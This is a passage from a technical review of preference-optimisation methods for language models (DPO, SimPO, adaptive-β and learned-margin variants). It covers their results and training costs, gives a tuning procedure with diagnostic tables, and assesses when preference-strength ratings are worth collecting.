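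Liao and colleagues adapt γ because they believe β only rescales gradients and doesn't move the solution. The slopes in the SimPO table contradict this, because β also changes the relative weights of pairs. Their own test of DPO on Mistral-7B contradicts it too, since β = 0.01 did fairly well and some other values left the model worse than before training. They report better results than existing methods and training costs 15–20% lower. They also say SimPO already saves about 20% over DPO by dropping the reference model, so much of the saving probably comes from that.

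Khorasani and colleagues adjust the steepness of the curve for each prompt. Their data, HelpSteer3, include a human judgement of how strong each preference is, from $k=1$ to $k=3$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-\tau k}{q(x)}\right),$$

where τ is the margin per point of strength and $q(x)$ is a learned number between ½ and 2. A prompt with $q=2$ gets a curve half as steep, centred on the same gap. To learn $q$, they split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They then measure the gaps on the group that each pilot did not see and fit a small network that predicts $q$ from the prompt. The most successful version also divides log-ratios by response length.

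On 800 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, the version with learned $q$ won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO according to a reward model, while the same method with $q$ fixed at 1 won 56.6%. In a direct comparison, the learned version beat the fixed one 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The interval reflects only variation across prompts, since every result comes from one seed.

At 8 billion parameters, the pilots took 1,133 updates in total and the final model took 150, so the whole procedure used about 8.5 times as many updates as one DPO run. That many updates could train DPO at eight different settings, but the published comparison used DPO only at β = 0.05.

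| Method | Chosen automatically | Still to choose, besides the learning rate | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β for each batch | starting β, α, momentum, filter | almost none |
| ε-DPO | β for each pair | starting β, ε | no extra passes |
| SimPER | – | – | none |
| ξ-DPO | margin | quantile | one pass over the data before training |
| Mutual information | γ for each pair | β, γ limits | probability of each response without its prompt |
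| Uncertainty-normalised margins | steepness for each prompt | β, τ, limits and penalty for $q$ | five pilot runs |

### A tuning procedure

Response lengths can be compared before any training. If the two responses in a pair often differ greatly in length, a length-normalised loss is worth including in the search. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the responses in the standard UltraFeedback pairs differed in length by an average of 47% of the longer response, and SimPO beat DPO for both models trained on those pairs. When the model being trained had written both responses, the difference was 22–30% and DPO did slightly better.

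For a loss that uses ratings, one should calculate the target for a typical rating gap and check whether training can move Δ that far. Rating a few hundred responses twice provides an estimate of the noise in the ratings. If two ratings of the same response typically differ by as much as the ratings of the two responses in a pair, only the preference label is worth using.

The next step is to plot the gaps against the point where the loss flattens, which is about Δ = 2.9/β for DPO and 1/β for the normalised hinge. For SimPO and the original hinge, the starting model's gaps show which pairs will affect training. For losses with a reference model, every gap starts at zero, so the plot requires a short trial run. If most pairs in a DPO trial at β = 0.1 end with Δ above 29, they have effectively stopped affecting training, and a lower β would keep them contributing for longer.

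The main search should vary β and the learning rate together, in a small grid or in two stages. After a staged search, two more runs with the neighbouring values of β at the final learning rate will reveal most interactions between the two. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the grid needs extending.

Each run should record the average gap, the log-probabilities of both responses, the KL divergence from the reference model and the share of idle pairs. A pair is idle when the slope of its loss is below a tenth of the starting value. Pan and colleagues plot a similar quantity, the distribution of the logistic weights after training. The diagnoses below follow from the slopes of the losses and the experiments already described, but nobody has tested them as a set.

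| What the record shows | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Small gaps and few idle pairs | updates too small | raise the learning rate |
| Many idle pairs early, low KL, little improvement | β too high | lower β |
| Gap and KL still rising while the score falls | over-optimisation | stop earlier, then raise β |
| Gap rising while both likelihoods fall steeply | responses too similar | remove near-duplicate pairs |
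| Gradient clipped on almost every batch | loss too large for the cap | rescale the loss or raise the cap |

Running two more seeds for each of the two best settings takes four runs and shows whether the difference between them is real. The final test should use fresh prompts, because the best score in a search tends to be too high, and those prompts should be the same for every method. When Khorasani and colleagues moved from a panel of 400 prompts to one of 800, ten of their eleven 8-billion-parameter models scored 1.2 to 3.8 points lower against the same DPO model. Such a widespread drop suggests that DPO happened to do worse on the first panel, and anyone comparing scores across panels would have mistaken that for a difference between methods.

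A comparison of methods should also give each one the same tuning budget. Fan and colleagues list three values of β for DPO and 24 settings for SimPO. Khorasani and colleagues list nine settings for their own method, eight for SimPO and none for DPO. *AdaDPO* is a better example, with 16 runs for each side of the comparison. Pilot runs should count towards the budget.

### When ratings are worth collecting

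HelpSteer3 includes human judgements of preference strength. Khorasani and colleagues used these judgements only as margins, with $q$ fixed at 1 and no length normalisation. Their method won 50.6% of comparisons with DPO at 1 billion parameters and 54.8% at 8 billion. ODPO, which uses slightly smaller margins, won 51.4% and 52.8%. These gains are modest partly because, at the start of training, the formula gives a pair with strength 3 only 1.3 times the weight of a pair with strength 1.

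Annotators' ratings of preference strength do carry information. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator's vote at a time and looked at pairs where the remaining annotators agreed on the better response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The strength ratings thus mainly identified a small share of doubtful labels, so a loss that uses them has little to correct.

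Ratings are most useful when they already exist, for instance because a reward model ranked the responses, and when many pairs are nearly tied but repeated ratings still agree. RDPO's results on UltraFeedback are a reason to try them in that case. Ratings can also be used to choose the training pairs, which requires no new loss. Pan and colleagues had a model write six responses to each prompt and paired the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. This favours wide rating gaps, so the exact size of a gap probably matters less once the pairs are chosen.

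Plain DPO is the more practical choice when each pair has a single label, when the ratings are noisy or when only about 15 runs are possible. Trying five values of a rating hyperparameter at the two best combinations of β and learning rate would add ten runs. These may have to be repeated for each new model, as they were for RDPO. A team that has only run DPO at β = 0.1 should try lower values before adding a rating hyperparameter, because this needs no new data.
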